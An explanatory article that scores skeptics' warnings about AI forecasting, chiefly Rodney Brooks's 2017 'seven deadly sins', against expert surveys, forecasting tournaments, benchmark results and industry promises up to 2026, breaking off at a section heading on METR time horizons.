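# How the skeptics' rules of thumb for AI forecasting have held up since 2017

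## What did the skeptics warn against, and how can a warning be scored?

Since the 1950s, researchers and companies have publicly predicted how fast artificial intelligence (AI) would progress, and a smaller group of skeptics has tried to explain why so many of those predictions fail. The skeptics often express their explanation as a warning, a rule of thumb about how AI predictions go wrong. They usually direct these warnings at promises, meaning confident public predictions of fast progress, most often from a company or its leader. The best-known list of warnings is by Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who once directed the Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and helped found the robot makers iRobot and Rethink Robotics. Brooks published the list in September 2017, long enough ago to compare it with events.

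The skeptics could point to earlier predictions that had failed. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) goes back to 1958, when the New York Times reported that the US Navy expected an early neural network to lead to a machine that could walk, talk and be conscious. Two years later, the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Governments and companies funded the field because of such hopes, then withdrew their funding in the 1970s and again at the end of the 1980s, periods researchers call AI winters. Melanie Mitchell, now a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, was advised to leave the words "artificial intelligence" off job applications after finishing a PhD in 1990.

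### AI in the autumn of 2017

By 2017, deep learning had been driving a revival in AI for five years. In this method, engineers show a many-layered neural network a large number of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the network's connections until each input, such as the pixels of a photograph, tends to produce the right output, such as the label "dog". In 2012, a network of this kind, trained on about a million images, set a record on the ImageNet test of object recognition. Large gains in speech recognition and translation followed. AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind laboratory, beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016, and another DeepMind system matched or beat human experts at many Atari video games without knowing the rules in advance.

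The same systems failed in ways that people do not, and Marcus (2018) collected examples in *Deep Learning*. When Robin Jia and Percy Liang inserted a distracting sentence into the passages of a reading test, the average accuracy of sixteen models fell from 75% to 36%. A successor to DeepMind's system could no longer play the Atari game Breakout properly after researchers at the company Vicarious changed the height of the paddle. Facebook launched a general-purpose assistant called M in 2015, then cut it back to a few chores such as calendar entries. Brooks (2017) judged that no program could understand a page of code as well as a student one month into a first computing class.

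The news stories that provoked Brooks were mostly about jobs. On September 2, 2017, Brooks read a story on the financial site MarketWatch saying that robots would take half of today's jobs in 10 to 20 years. Its chart showed the number of American grounds and maintenance workers falling from a million to 50,000. Brooks asked how many robots were then doing that work and how many realistic demonstrations there had been, and the answer to both was zero.

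According to Visual Capitalist's *Visualizing the Jobs Lost to Automation*, the chart's designer took the probabilities of automation that the Oxford researchers Carl Frey and Michael Osborne had estimated for each occupation in 2013, and applied them to the American workforce of 2016 to get an expected value. An occupation with a million workers and a 95% probability of automation would shrink to 50,000 workers. But the 95% expresses uncertainty about whether machines could take over the whole occupation, and the chart presented it as a forecast that 950,000 people would lose their jobs.

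Other predictions went further. The technology writer Vivek Wadhwa predicted that 80 to 90 percent of US jobs would disappear in 10 to 15 years. ITIF, a Washington think tank that rejected such claims, cites his prediction in *Unfortunately, Technology Will Not Eliminate Many Jobs* (2017). A few months later, MIT Technology Review's *Every study we could find on what automation will do to jobs* (2018) compared the available estimates and found them "all over the map".

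Brooks also addressed larger claims, which he sorted into four kinds. The first was that artificial general intelligence (AGI) was near, where AGI means an autonomous agent that operates in the world much as a living being does. The second was the Singularity, in which an AI better than people at AI research would improve itself at a runaway pace. The other two were disasters, in which a very capable machine would either pursue goals that conflict with human values or come to hate people.

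### The seven warnings

Brooks first posted the essay on a personal website, as *The Seven Deadly Sins of Predicting the Future of AI*. A shorter version, MIT Technology Review's *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions* (2017), appeared on October 6. The warnings are the same in both, in this order:

1. Over- and underestimating. Brooks started from Amara's law, the futurist Roy Amara's saying that people overestimate a technology's effect in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. On Brooks's reading, people had overestimated AI in the 1960s and the 1980s and were doing so again, while probably underestimating its distant future.
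2. Imagining magic. Nobody knows the limits of a technology that is far enough ahead of today's, so it is easy to credit it with unlimited power. No one can refute a claim about such a technology, and Brooks counted arguments of this sort as faith.
3. Performance versus competence. Performance is doing a given task well; competence is the wider ability that a person who did it well would have. People see a machine perform and assume the competence, which Brooks thought a bad mistake about systems as narrow as those of 2017.
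4. Suitcase words. This was the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky's term for a word such as "learning" that packs many different meanings together. A machine that "learns" or "reads" does a sliver of what the word covers in people, and the public hears the whole. Brooks listed 22 such verbs, from "anticipate" to "write".
5. Exponentials. People extend a run of doublings as if a law guaranteed the next one. A doubling trend can hit a physical limit or run out of customers, and some trends were never exponential to begin with. Brooks put AI in this last group, because deep learning had been thirty years in the making and looked like an isolated event.
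6. Hollywood scenarios. Films often add one invention to a world that is otherwise unchanged, and Brooks accused forecasters of AI disaster of the same habit. Long before any dangerous superintelligence there would be many weaker and merely annoying machines, and people would adapt to them along the way.
7. Speed of deployment. A web company can release new code at almost no cost, but hardware is expensive and stays in service for decades. The deployment lag, the time between a system working and its being widely used, is therefore far longer in robotics and AI than people inside or outside the field imagine.

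Almost every warning on the list is advice to expect less from AI or to expect it later. Amara's law warns against underestimating a technology's long-run effects as well as overestimating its short-run ones, but Brooks introduced the other six mistakes as reasons why the long run would be longer than people thought.

Econlib's *Rodney Brooks on Artificial Intelligence* (2018) discussed the essay at length, and Wladawsky-Berger (2025) still used it to explain why AI predictions had turned out wrong. Brooks has repeated the warning about deployment. His 2026 post, *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, blames bad predictions on people who jump between the time scales of research and of use. Unlike most critics, Brooks (2018) also put dates on his own forecasts, starting on January 1 of that year.

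### What Marcus and Mitchell added

Gary Marcus, a psychologist then at New York University, published a critique of deep learning in January 2018 that listed ten limits. Marcus argued that deep learning needs very large amounts of data, transfers poorly to new situations, has no natural way to represent nested structure such as a clause within a sentence, and struggles with inferences that go beyond the text. He also argued that it is opaque, makes little use of what people already know, does not separate causes from correlations, and presumes a stable world. Finally, he argued that its answers are often right but not trustworthy, and that engineers find it hard to build on.

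Marcus traced many of these limits to neural networks' inability to go beyond the examples they had seen (extrapolation), though they could fill gaps between them (interpolation). In a 1997 experiment, Marcus trained small networks to repeat whatever number they received, using only even numbers written in binary. The networks then handled other even numbers but failed on odd ones: given 15, they returned 14. Every even number ends in 0 in binary, so no training example had required the last digit of the output to be 1. Marcus held that the much larger networks of 2018 had the same weakness, that deep learning "may well be approaching a wall", and that AGI would need other methods alongside it.

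Marcus's critique overlaps with what Brooks wrote about overestimation, performance and competence, and exponentials. But Brooks described forecasters' habits of mind, while Marcus described defects in a technique, which researchers can test. Marcus supplied test questions, such as whether sticking a pin into a carrot makes a hole in the carrot or in the pin, and said he knew of nobody who had tried to answer that kind of question with deep learning.

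Mitchell's 2021 paper opens with failed promises about driverless cars, including Elon Musk's 2019 statement that Tesla would have over a million fully self-driving cars within a year. It then names four fallacies. One is the belief that narrow intelligence lies on a continuum with general intelligence, so that every advance counts as a step toward AGI. Mitchell borrows the engineer Stuart Dreyfus's comparison of this belief to saying that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress toward the moon. Brooks's warning about performance and competence is similar. Another fallacy, "wishful mnemonics", resembles the problem with suitcase words. The computer scientist Drew McDermott coined the phrase in 1976 for programmers who label a piece of code "UNDERSTAND" and then believe the label. Mitchell extended it to benchmarks, the fixed sets of test problems that researchers use to compare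 AI systems. For example, a high score on a test named for "reading comprehension" does not necessarily mean that a system comprehends what it reads.

The other two fallacies have no counterpart on Brooks's list. One is assuming that what is easy for people is easy for machines, when walking down a crowded sidewalk has proved harder to automate than chess. The other is assuming that intelligence is all in the brain and doesn't depend on having a body. Warnings against these fallacies imply that machines should master mathematics and board games before perception and movement, which makes them more informative than a general instruction to expect delay.

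The agreement among the three critics is weaker evidence than it looks because they were in contact. Mitchell cites Marcus, quotes Brooks, and thanks Brooks for comments on a draft. Neither Marcus nor Mitchell lists deployment lag among their numbered points, so Brooks is the main source for that warning.

### From a warning to a score

To check a warning, one has to turn it into an instruction to a forecaster. The seven come out roughly as follows.

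| Warning | What a forecaster who heeded it would do |
|---|---|
| Over- and underestimating | Expect less in the next few years and more in the distant future |
| Imagining magic | Give little weight to claims that set no limits on a future system |
| Performance versus competence | Expect a system to fail at tasks near the one it does well |
| Suitcase words | Discount reports that describe a system with human verbs |
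| Exponentials | Expect a growth trend to slow or stop |
| Hollywood scenarios | Expect gradual change, with time to adapt |
| Speed of deployment | Put the date of wide use years or decades later |

A warning deserves credit as a prediction if following it would have moved a forecast closer to the outcome, so the credit depends on which forecast needed correcting. Suppose a company promises some ability by 2020, experts expect it in 2027, and it arrives in 2024. If a skeptic persuades everyone to add three years, the company's forecast improves, moving from 2020 to 2023, but the experts' forecast gets worse, moving from 2027 to 2030. The size of the shift also matters, though few of the warnings include one. Adding ten years would have moved even the company's forecast further from the outcome, to 2030, leaving it six years off instead of four.

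The skeptics' warnings therefore need to be compared with both the promises of the day, which Brooks wrote against, and what experts expected at the time. The ​second comparison is the harder test, because almost any skeptic looks wise next to a prediction that nine in ten jobs will vanish by 2032.

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) surveyed researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015. In May and June 2016, 352 of them replied, 21% of those contacted. They gave probabilities for 32 milestones, and on average expected 20 of these to become feasible within ten years. Their forecasts were 2026 for writing high-school essays, 2027 for driving trucks and 2053 for surgery. They gave a 50% chance that unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people within 45 years, and a 10% chance of it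 within nine.

The "median expert forecast" in this survey is the year in which the average of the respondents' probability curves reached 50%, not the middle respondent's answer. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers to show how the probability of the event rises year by year, then averaged the curves. Respondents disagreed widely. Those who had studied in Asia as undergraduates expected machines to outdo people at every task in 30 years, and those who had studied in North America expected it in 74. Wording mattered even more, since the forecast was 45 years when the survey asked about automating all tasks and 122 when it asked other respondents about automating all occupations, which is nearly the same question. A warning may therefore look good against one version of the expert forecast and bad against the other.

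The survey also asked when machines *could* do something, while promises about jobs concern what employers will have done. The expert dates are a fair comparison for warnings about ability, but much less useful for judging the speed of deployment, because the lag before employers adopt a system begins only once it works.

### The Brier score

Where forecasters gave probabilities, the usual measure is the Brier score. Take the probability a forecaster gave to an event, subtract 1 if the event happened or 0 if it did not, and square the result. Over N questions the score is the average:

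B = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

where pᵢ is the stated probability for question i and oᵢ is the outcome. Zero is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. Someone who says 50% every time scores 0.25. Squaring makes confident mistakes expensive: 90% on an event that fails to happen costs 0.81, and 60% costs 0.36.

Suppose three people forecast two events. One did not happen by its date, and the other did. The probabilities below are invented.

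| Forecaster | Probability for the event that failed to happen | Probability for the event that happened | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promiser | 90% | 90% | (0.81 + 0.01) / 2 = 0.41 |
| Expert | 50% | 60% | (0.25 + 0.16) / 2 = 0.205 |
| Skeptic | 10% | 20% | (0.01 + 0.64) / 2 = 0.325 |

The skeptic scores better than the promiser, but both score worse than the expert and worse than someone who answers 50% to everything.

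The skeptic's warning can earn or lose credit depending on whose forecasts it changes. Suppose it persuades the others to lower each probability by 20 percentage points. The promiser's forecasts fall to 70% and 70%, which improves the score from 0.41 to 0.29. The expert's forecasts fall to 30% and 40%, which worsens the score from 0.205 to 0.225.

The result in this example also depends on which questions are counted. The skeptic's score is nearly perfect if we count only the failed event, and the promiser's is if we count only the other one. A critic who collects broken promises, as Mitchell does on the paper's first page, will find that the skeptics were always right, and an enthusiast who collects breakthroughs will find the opposite. A fair count has to include questions chosen before anyone knew the answers.

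### Vague warnings and lucky ones

Most warnings carry no probability or date, which makes them hard to prove wrong. Amara's law sets no end to the short run, so people can attribute any disappointment to the short run and any result that exceeds expectations to the long run. The warning that deep learning "may well be approaching a wall" is just as hard to refute, since it gives no date for hitting the wall and no way to measure whether it has happened. Brooks complained that nobody can refute claims about magical future technology, and his complaint applies to some of the warnings too.

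Brooks closed by advising readers to check any pundit's argument against the seven mistakes, and added that in practice "one can always find two or three or four". If so, finding a few of them does little to help a reader tell which predictions will fail, because nearly every prediction contains some.

The warnings can also conflict with each other. A reader of Brooks's post remarked that Amara's law, with its slow start and later surprises, seems to support expecting exponential growth, while the warning about exponentials counts against it. A skeptic who can choose between them afterward will always be right. Another reader disputed the claim that no robots did groundskeeping by pointing to robotic lawnmowers already on sale. Brooks, who had owned one around 2000, answered that home mowers were very different from what professional groundskeeping needs. He may well be right, but the exchange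 shows that a claim of "zero" can depend on a definition the critic supplies later.

Some of the claims are more specific. Brooks wrote that real deployment of self-driving cars could well come four, five or six decades after a German van drove itself along a public freeway in 1987, which means between 2027 and 2047. "Real deployment" still needs a definition, but once it has one, the claim can be proven wrong, so it deserves more credit if it turns out to be right.

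A forecaster can also be right by luck. Ambitious projects tend to run late, so someone who answered "not by then" to every promise about AI would have a respectable record without knowing anything about AI. A skeptic deserves more credit than that only for predicting which promises will fail or for getting the cause right.

Brooks's deployment warning and Marcus's account of deep learning both gave reasons to doubt that driverless cars would fill the roads by 2020. The difference between the reasons matters because someone who was right about 2020 for the wrong one would misjudge the years that followed. Brooks pointed out that many of the cars people were buying in 2017 would still be in use in 2040. If the age of the fleet is the obstacle, a taxi company can get around it by buying new vehicles, and its service could grow quickly once the software works. But new vehicles don't help if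 the obstacle is software that breaks down in situations unlike its training data.

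## Did forecasters expect too much of AI in the short run?

Brooks illustrated Amara's law with the Global Positioning System (GPS). The United States began launching the satellites in 1978 to help its forces deliver munitions precisely. The program nearly ended several times in the 1980s, and the military first used it for that purpose in war in 1991. GPS now also tracks runners through their watches and synchronizes the clocks of power grids and stock exchanges, uses that nobody had in mind in 1978. In an interview with Econlib, Brooks added the example of computers. Films from around 1960 drew on the fear that mainframes would soon replace company librarians. That replacement took fifty years, yet hardly anyone foresaw that people would be able to look up the world's knowledge on a device in their pocket.

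Amara's law does not define how long the short run lasts. It lasted 13 years for GPS and about fifty for the librarians, so someone in 2017 making forecasts for 2026 could not tell from the law alone whether to lower or raise them.

But Brooks did say that people were overestimating AI in 2017, and nine years is short compared with either of those examples. If he was right and the period up to 2026 counts as AI's short run, forecasts with deadlines in that period should have predicted more progress than occurred. Several groups have recorded and scored such forecasts.

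### What AI researchers expected in 2016

The earliest good test is the survey by Grace and colleagues, who chose their 32 milestones in 2016, before anyone knew the outcomes. In *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*, written for AI Impacts, the group behind the survey, Levermore (2023) judged that ten of the milestones had happened by February 2023, compared with about nine implied by the experts' probabilities.

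Levermore also calculated a Brier score for the experts, then recalculated it as if they had expected every milestone later or sooner than they did.

| Version of the experts' forecasts | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Every wait 1.5 times as long | 0.27 |
| Every wait 1.2 times as long | 0.25 |
| As the experts gave them | 0.21 |
| Every wait 1.2 times shorter | 0.24 |
| Every wait 1.5 times shorter | 0.29 |
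| Dates shuffled at random among the milestones | 0.31 |

(The post's summary gives 0.26 instead of 0.27.) If these experts had taken a skeptic's advice and made all their timelines 20% longer, they would have been no more accurate than someone who answers 50% to every question. Shortening the timelines would have reduced their accuracy similarly. The poor score for shuffled dates suggests that the experts also had some idea of which tasks AI would be able to do first.

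The differences are small for a set of 32 questions, and some of the verdicts are debatable. For example, Levermore ruled that AI could not yet earn high marks for a high-school essay. Counting the essay as a success would raise the experts' score to 0.24 and both of the 1.5-fold versions to 0.29, so the experts would still have the better score. The method also rounds probabilities down. If the experts gave a milestone a 10% chance within three years and 50% within ten, Levermore used 10% for the five-and-a-half-year period, which makes the experts look more cautious than they were.

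The experts' errors went in both directions. They expected AI to need ten years to write simple Python programs, and it took about half that. They gave a 90% chance that AI would beat the best human players of the video game Angry Birds within six years, but it did not, perhaps because no leading laboratory tried. In general, milestones in text and code came sooner than they expected, and those in games and robotics came later. The writer Scott Alexander graded the same list separately in *Through a Glass Darkly* and found that the experts had placed six milestones too early and six too late.

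Alexander nevertheless suspected that the experts had been lucky, because Grace repeated the survey in 2022 and the new answers were much worse. Nine milestones arrived sooner than the median forecast and none arrived later. That count exaggerates the bias, because Alexander graded the forecasts before any of the new median dates had passed, so no milestone could yet be late. But the experts had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of arriving so early, and one would expect only about three such surprises among 32 well-calibrated forecasts. ChatGPT, released three months after the survey closed, met five milestones that the experts had put four to ten years away. They also gave 2027 as the date for winning at top-level poker, which a program had already done in 2019.

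Alexander's explanation is that people asked about an unfamiliar technology give a number of years that sounds reasonable, about three for something that sounds easy, five to ten for something harder, and fifty for something very hard. If an event happens in 2023, someone who always answers "six years" will be one year too early in 2016 and five years too late in 2022. Between the two surveys, the typical forecast date did move three years later, half the six years it would have moved if forecasters had kept giving the same number of years. The very hard milestones also fit this explanation. In 2016, experts predicted that AI would prove theorems worthy of a top mathematics journal in 2066, fifty years away, and it was doing so by 2026.

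### Forecasting contests on benchmarks

In *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, reported on a test whose outcomes were less open to argument. In August 2021, Steinhardt had commissioned people who forecast for money on the platform Hypermind to predict the best scores AI systems would reach on several benchmarks. The two main ones were MATH, a set of math contest problems, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions ranging from high school to professional level.

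When the forecasts were made, the best system scored 6.9% on MATH. The forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022 and 52% by 2025, and Steinhardt found the 2025 forecast surprisingly high. The actual score in June 2022 was 50.3%, so nearly four years of expected progress had come in less than one year. On MMLU they expected 57.1% and the result was 67.5%. Both results fell outside the forecasters' 90% confidence intervals.

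The one benchmark that lagged behind the forecasts measured how well a system recognizes images altered to fool it. Forecasters expected a score of 70.4%, and the result was 66.6%. Amara's law would have helped only in this case, out of the four. The benchmark tested reliability, which Marcus had named as a weakness of deep learning.

Low effort due to the small prizes probably does not fully explain the forecasters' errors. Steinhardt also paid Samotsvety, a team with a strong record, about $2,500 to forecast the MATH score in 2026, and the score of June 2022 was already at about the 75th percentile of that forecast. Forecasters often give ranges that are too narrow. *Forecasting AI 2025 update* (Carlini, 2025) asked readers for 90% ranges on questions about AI in 2027 and 2030. On one question, about programming contests, the ranges were so narrow and scattered that at most half could turn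 out to be right.

Some forecasters learned from the surprise. In July 2022, Steinhardt and users of the forecasting site Metaculus each predicted the scores for June 2023. The results, 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU, fell comfortably within Steinhardt's ranges, and the Metaculus forecast was slightly better than his. The Hypermind forecasters again predicted far too low a score on MMLU.

The largest contest of this period began in 2022, when the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people to forecast threats to humanity. Some were subject experts and others were superforecasters, people selected for their excellent records in earlier tournaments. Three years later, the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* scored the 38 questions that had known answers, four of which concerned AI benchmarks and contests.

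| Outcome | Probability from experts | Probability from superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

On the Olympiad question alone, these probabilities give Brier scores of about 0.84 for the experts and 0.95 for the superforecasters, close to the worst possible score of 1. If they had followed advice to expect less of AI, both groups' forecasts would have been even further from the outcome.

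The same participants expected too much of climate technology. The experts forecast that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters said $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups also expected machines to capture at least thirty times as much carbon dioxide from the air as they actually did. So the first half of Amara's law held for climate technology but not for AI, even though the same people made both sets of forecasts in the same year. An automatic rule that predicted no change would have failed badly on the AI benchmarks, but it did at least as well as the typical participant over all 38 questions, partly because many of them concerned unlikely events or slow trends.

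Open Philanthropy published an analysis of another tournament with cash prizes, on Metaculus, which also found that forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks.

People who already expected rapid progress did better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scored forecasts for the end of 2025 from 421 people, many of them readers of the AI Digest newsletter. Half of them expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. Even so, their median forecast was not too high on most benchmarks. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, it was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. It was too low on a cybersecurity test (62% forecast, 82% actual) and a test of computer use (60%, 72.6%), and too high on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems (88%, 80.9%).

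### Todd's scoring of the past 18 months

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public every month (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). One panel member, the writer Benjamin Todd, had argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030. In October 2026 he checked those earlier claims, the forecasts made for LEAP and several forecasts by other people in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*.

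| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Time horizon at 80% success | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026; Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours in April 2026 |
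| Annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic together | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open mathematics problem | AI researchers in December 2024: about 2054 | September 2026 |

On the first two questions, Todd had been more optimistic than most of the panel, so the typical forecast was even further off. FrontierMath's publisher found errors in 42% of the problems and released a corrected version on June 12, 2026, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Part of the later rise to 94% may come from the corrections. But by the end of 2025, the score on the old version had already passed Todd's forecast for 2026.

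Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) shows how quickly forecasts of METR's time horizon went out of date. The time horizon is how long a task a model can complete at a given success rate, measured by the time a skilled human would need. When a LEAP survey opened on April 20, 2026, the longest time horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On May 8, with the survey still open, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a new Anthropic model.

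The largest miss was in mathematics. In the December 2024 survey of more than a thousand AI researchers, the median date for solving a problem of the stature of the Millennium Prize problems was about 28 years too late. The LEAP panel came closer. In its *Wave 2* (2025), the median expert gave a 10% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help to, by 2027, and 20% by 2030. Doubters on the panel pointed out that mathematicians had solved only one of the seven in 25 years, and that Olympiad problems can be solved in an afternoon with known techniques. Some also noted that the prize rules require at least two years between publication and award, so their low probabilities may partly reflect the time verification takes. Todd gave 7% for the end of 2027 and calls that forecast "woefully off".

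Todd concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI the most. Experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. Only company leaders were mostly too optimistic, and Todd thought they were just slightly so, since what they said would happen in six months took six to 18 months.

Todd gives two reasons for the errors. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the previous year's faster progress would continue, so Todd chose numbers about halfway between that trend and the older, slower one, but the faster trend continued. Todd had also misread how benchmark scores rise. Going from 2% to 4% takes about as much progress as going from 10% to 20%, so a system can be improving quickly even while its score is low.

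Ajeya Cotra, another experienced forecaster, also underestimated progress. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) revisits a January prediction that the time horizon at 50% success would rise from about five hours to 24 by the end of the year. Within weeks, METR estimated about 12 hours for a new model, although the estimate was very uncertain (5.3 to 66 hours). In August, *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) scored ten more of Cotra's January predictions and found that overall progress was 30 to 50% faster than predicted. Mathematics was well ahead, while video and practical logistics were roughly on schedule.

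Forecasts of AGI have moved in the same direction. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* compared five kinds of experts and found that every group had brought its dates forward in recent years. If the earlier dates had been well judged, the groups would be expected to push them back about as often as they brought them forward. But a single surprise could have moved all five groups, so their agreement is weaker evidence than five independent changes of mind.

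### The promises that missed their dates

Brooks aimed his warning mainly at bolder claims than these, and it held up better against them. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks twelve prominent predictions, five of which had been settled by August 2026. Only one came true, a prediction that AI would win an Olympiad gold medal by 2025, on which the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky had bet against the researcher Paul Christiano. The four that failed include one promise each from Elon Musk, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman.

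Musk predicted AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025. A year after that deadline, this has not happened, at least if "smarter" covers everything people do with their minds. Cotra judged in August 2026 that AI was clearly unable to organize a wedding for 100 guests by itself, and was unsure whether it could manage a child's birthday party. In the spring of 2026, LEAP's experts gave 2050 as their median date for AI that beats nearly all professionals at non-physical work, assuming that it comes this century. A defender of Musk could argue that his prediction came true within a year of its deadline, but only in mathematics.

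Amodei said in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months. Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* cites later public estimates of 25 to 30% at major companies. Intelligibberish's *AI Prediction Scorecard* (2025) reports that Amodei maintained the prediction had come true within Anthropic, and that the research group Redwood Research disputed this. If Amodei was right, the prediction came true at one company roughly on time, but it still missed its deadline across the software industry. No count of the world's code shows whether or when it has come true since.

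It is hardest to say when, if at all, Altman's prediction came true. He wrote only that AI agents "may" join the workforce in 2025, and there is no agreed test for joining a workforce. By Todd's figures, Anthropic's annualized revenue was around $65 billion in September 2026, so businesses were clearly paying for AI to do something. A lenient judge might say the prediction came true a year late, but one who required a large change in employment would say it had not yet come true.

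The success rate of one in five is an unfair measure of the industry's optimism because the Ledger picks the loudest predictions and those with the earliest deadlines are judged first, so the most reckless are overrepresented. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, offers a broader sample. Each year its writers make about ten predictions for the next twelve months and grade them in the next edition. Of 69 predictions made from 2018 to 2025, 33 came true, 13 partly did and 23 failed, so these forecasters were not especially reliable, but they weren't hopelessly optimistic either.

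Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, suggested to Fortune (2025) that people's views of AI influence which career they choose. If those with the most faith in current methods join AI companies, the companies' leaders will probably be more optimistic than other experts, so it makes sense to add some time to the dates they predict.

Todd estimates that forecasters should have multiplied the leaders' predicted waiting times by between one and three. He also reports that events moved at 70 to 90% of the pace in *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 in which AI takes over AI research within a few years. Stretching its timetable by 11 to 43% would have corrected it. Both corrections favor the skeptics, but they amount to months. Adding ten years instead would have produced a less accurate forecast than the leaders' own.

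### Ability and its effects

Musk's failed promise was about what AI can do, while Amodei's and Altman's also depended on what employers and programmers would do with it. So did Geoffrey Hinton's prediction about radiologists, the fourth failure on the Ledger's list. Most of the forecasts that proved too low were about ability alone, so deployment lag did not affect them.

Forecasters overestimated some of AI's short-run effects and underestimated others, so it is too simple to say that people underestimate its abilities and overestimate its effects. Even enthusiasts underestimated revenue. The 421 forecasters whom Epoch AI scored expected the leading companies' annualized revenue to reach $16 billion by the end of 2025, and it reached $30.4 billion. The forecasters overestimated public concern, expecting 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem when about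 0.6% did. Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on economic output and employment by now. Lowering the forecasts in line with Amara's law would have made the one for public concern more accurate but increased the error in the revenue forecast.

A higher benchmark score may not mean an equal gain in useful ability. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared time horizons estimated from benchmarks with data on work inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the benchmark-based estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. A forecaster could therefore have underestimated AI's progress on METR's tasks while overestimating its ability to do engineers' everyday work.

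Todd's scoring is limited as evidence because it largely covers things that are easy to measure, and Cotra observed that tasks that are easy to specify also tend to be easier for AI. It has no questions about household robots or how reliably an agent works when left alone for a week. Its questions are also related, since a single improvement in how models reason could raise results on programming and on both mathematics questions, FrontierMath and the famous open problem. The five low forecasts therefore amount to less than five separate pieces of evidence. Todd also chose which forecasts to discuss, but is unlikely to have chosen them to look good, since they include so many of Todd's own mistakes.

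Progress was unusually fast during the 18 months, so that period cannot show whether people expected too much in 2017, when Brooks wrote, or whether forecasters who have now raised their expectations will overshoot next. Judgments of forecasts can also change as more of the predicted dates pass. Researchers' 2016 forecasts looked well calibrated after six years, but after ten their date for important new theorems was wrong by four decades.

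## Did the exponential trends stop?

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in every equal stretch of time. If it starts at x₀ and doubles every d years, then after t years it has reached

x(t) = x₀ × 2^(t/d)

Brooks illustrated the danger of extending such a curve with the iPod, Apple's portable music player. Its storage roughly doubled every year until it reached 160 gigabytes (GB) in 2007. Ten more years of doubling would have produced an iPod with about 160,000 GB in 2017. Apple never sold one, because most people's music already fitted on the 2007 model. The best iPhone of 2017 had 256 GB. Brooks had felt the appeal of these curves too. "The Other Exponentials", Brooks's 2004 article for MIT Technology Review, described how many technologies besides computer chips were improving at a startling pace.

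Brooks warns that an exponential trend ends when it reaches a physical limit or when people stop wanting more, as happened with the iPod's storage capacity. Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, depends on making transistors smaller, and they cannot be smaller than atoms.

Exponential trends certainly do stop eventually, but usually the trend itself doesn't show when. Growth that eventually levels off follows an S-shaped curve, and the early part of that curve looks just like an exponential. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI systems, has this problem with its own data. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, small differences in the data would lead to wildly different estimates of the ceiling. To predict when a trend will stop, a forecaster therefore has to find out what will run out.

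### Computing power and efficiency

Developers measure the computing power (compute) used to train a model by counting arithmetic operations. Training OpenAI's GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ operations in 2020. Anthropic has published no figure for Claude Mythos Preview, its leading model of April 2026, but one outside guess based on the company's supply of chips is about 10²⁷. If that is right, training compute rose about 3,000-fold in six years, or roughly fourfold a year, which is close to the longer trend.

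Engineers also learned to get more out of each operation. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* compared models' abilities with the compute used to train them, and estimated that reaching a given level takes about six times less training compute each year. At that rate, a model that costs $100 million to train would cost under $500,000 to match three years later, even if chips got no cheaper. This may overstate the saving, because recent models do much of their reasoning when they answer a question, which moves some of the compute from training to use.

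Neither compute nor efficiency had stopped growing exponentially by 2026. But both are inputs, and a forecaster also needs to know how much more AI can do as a result.

### How METR measures a time horizon

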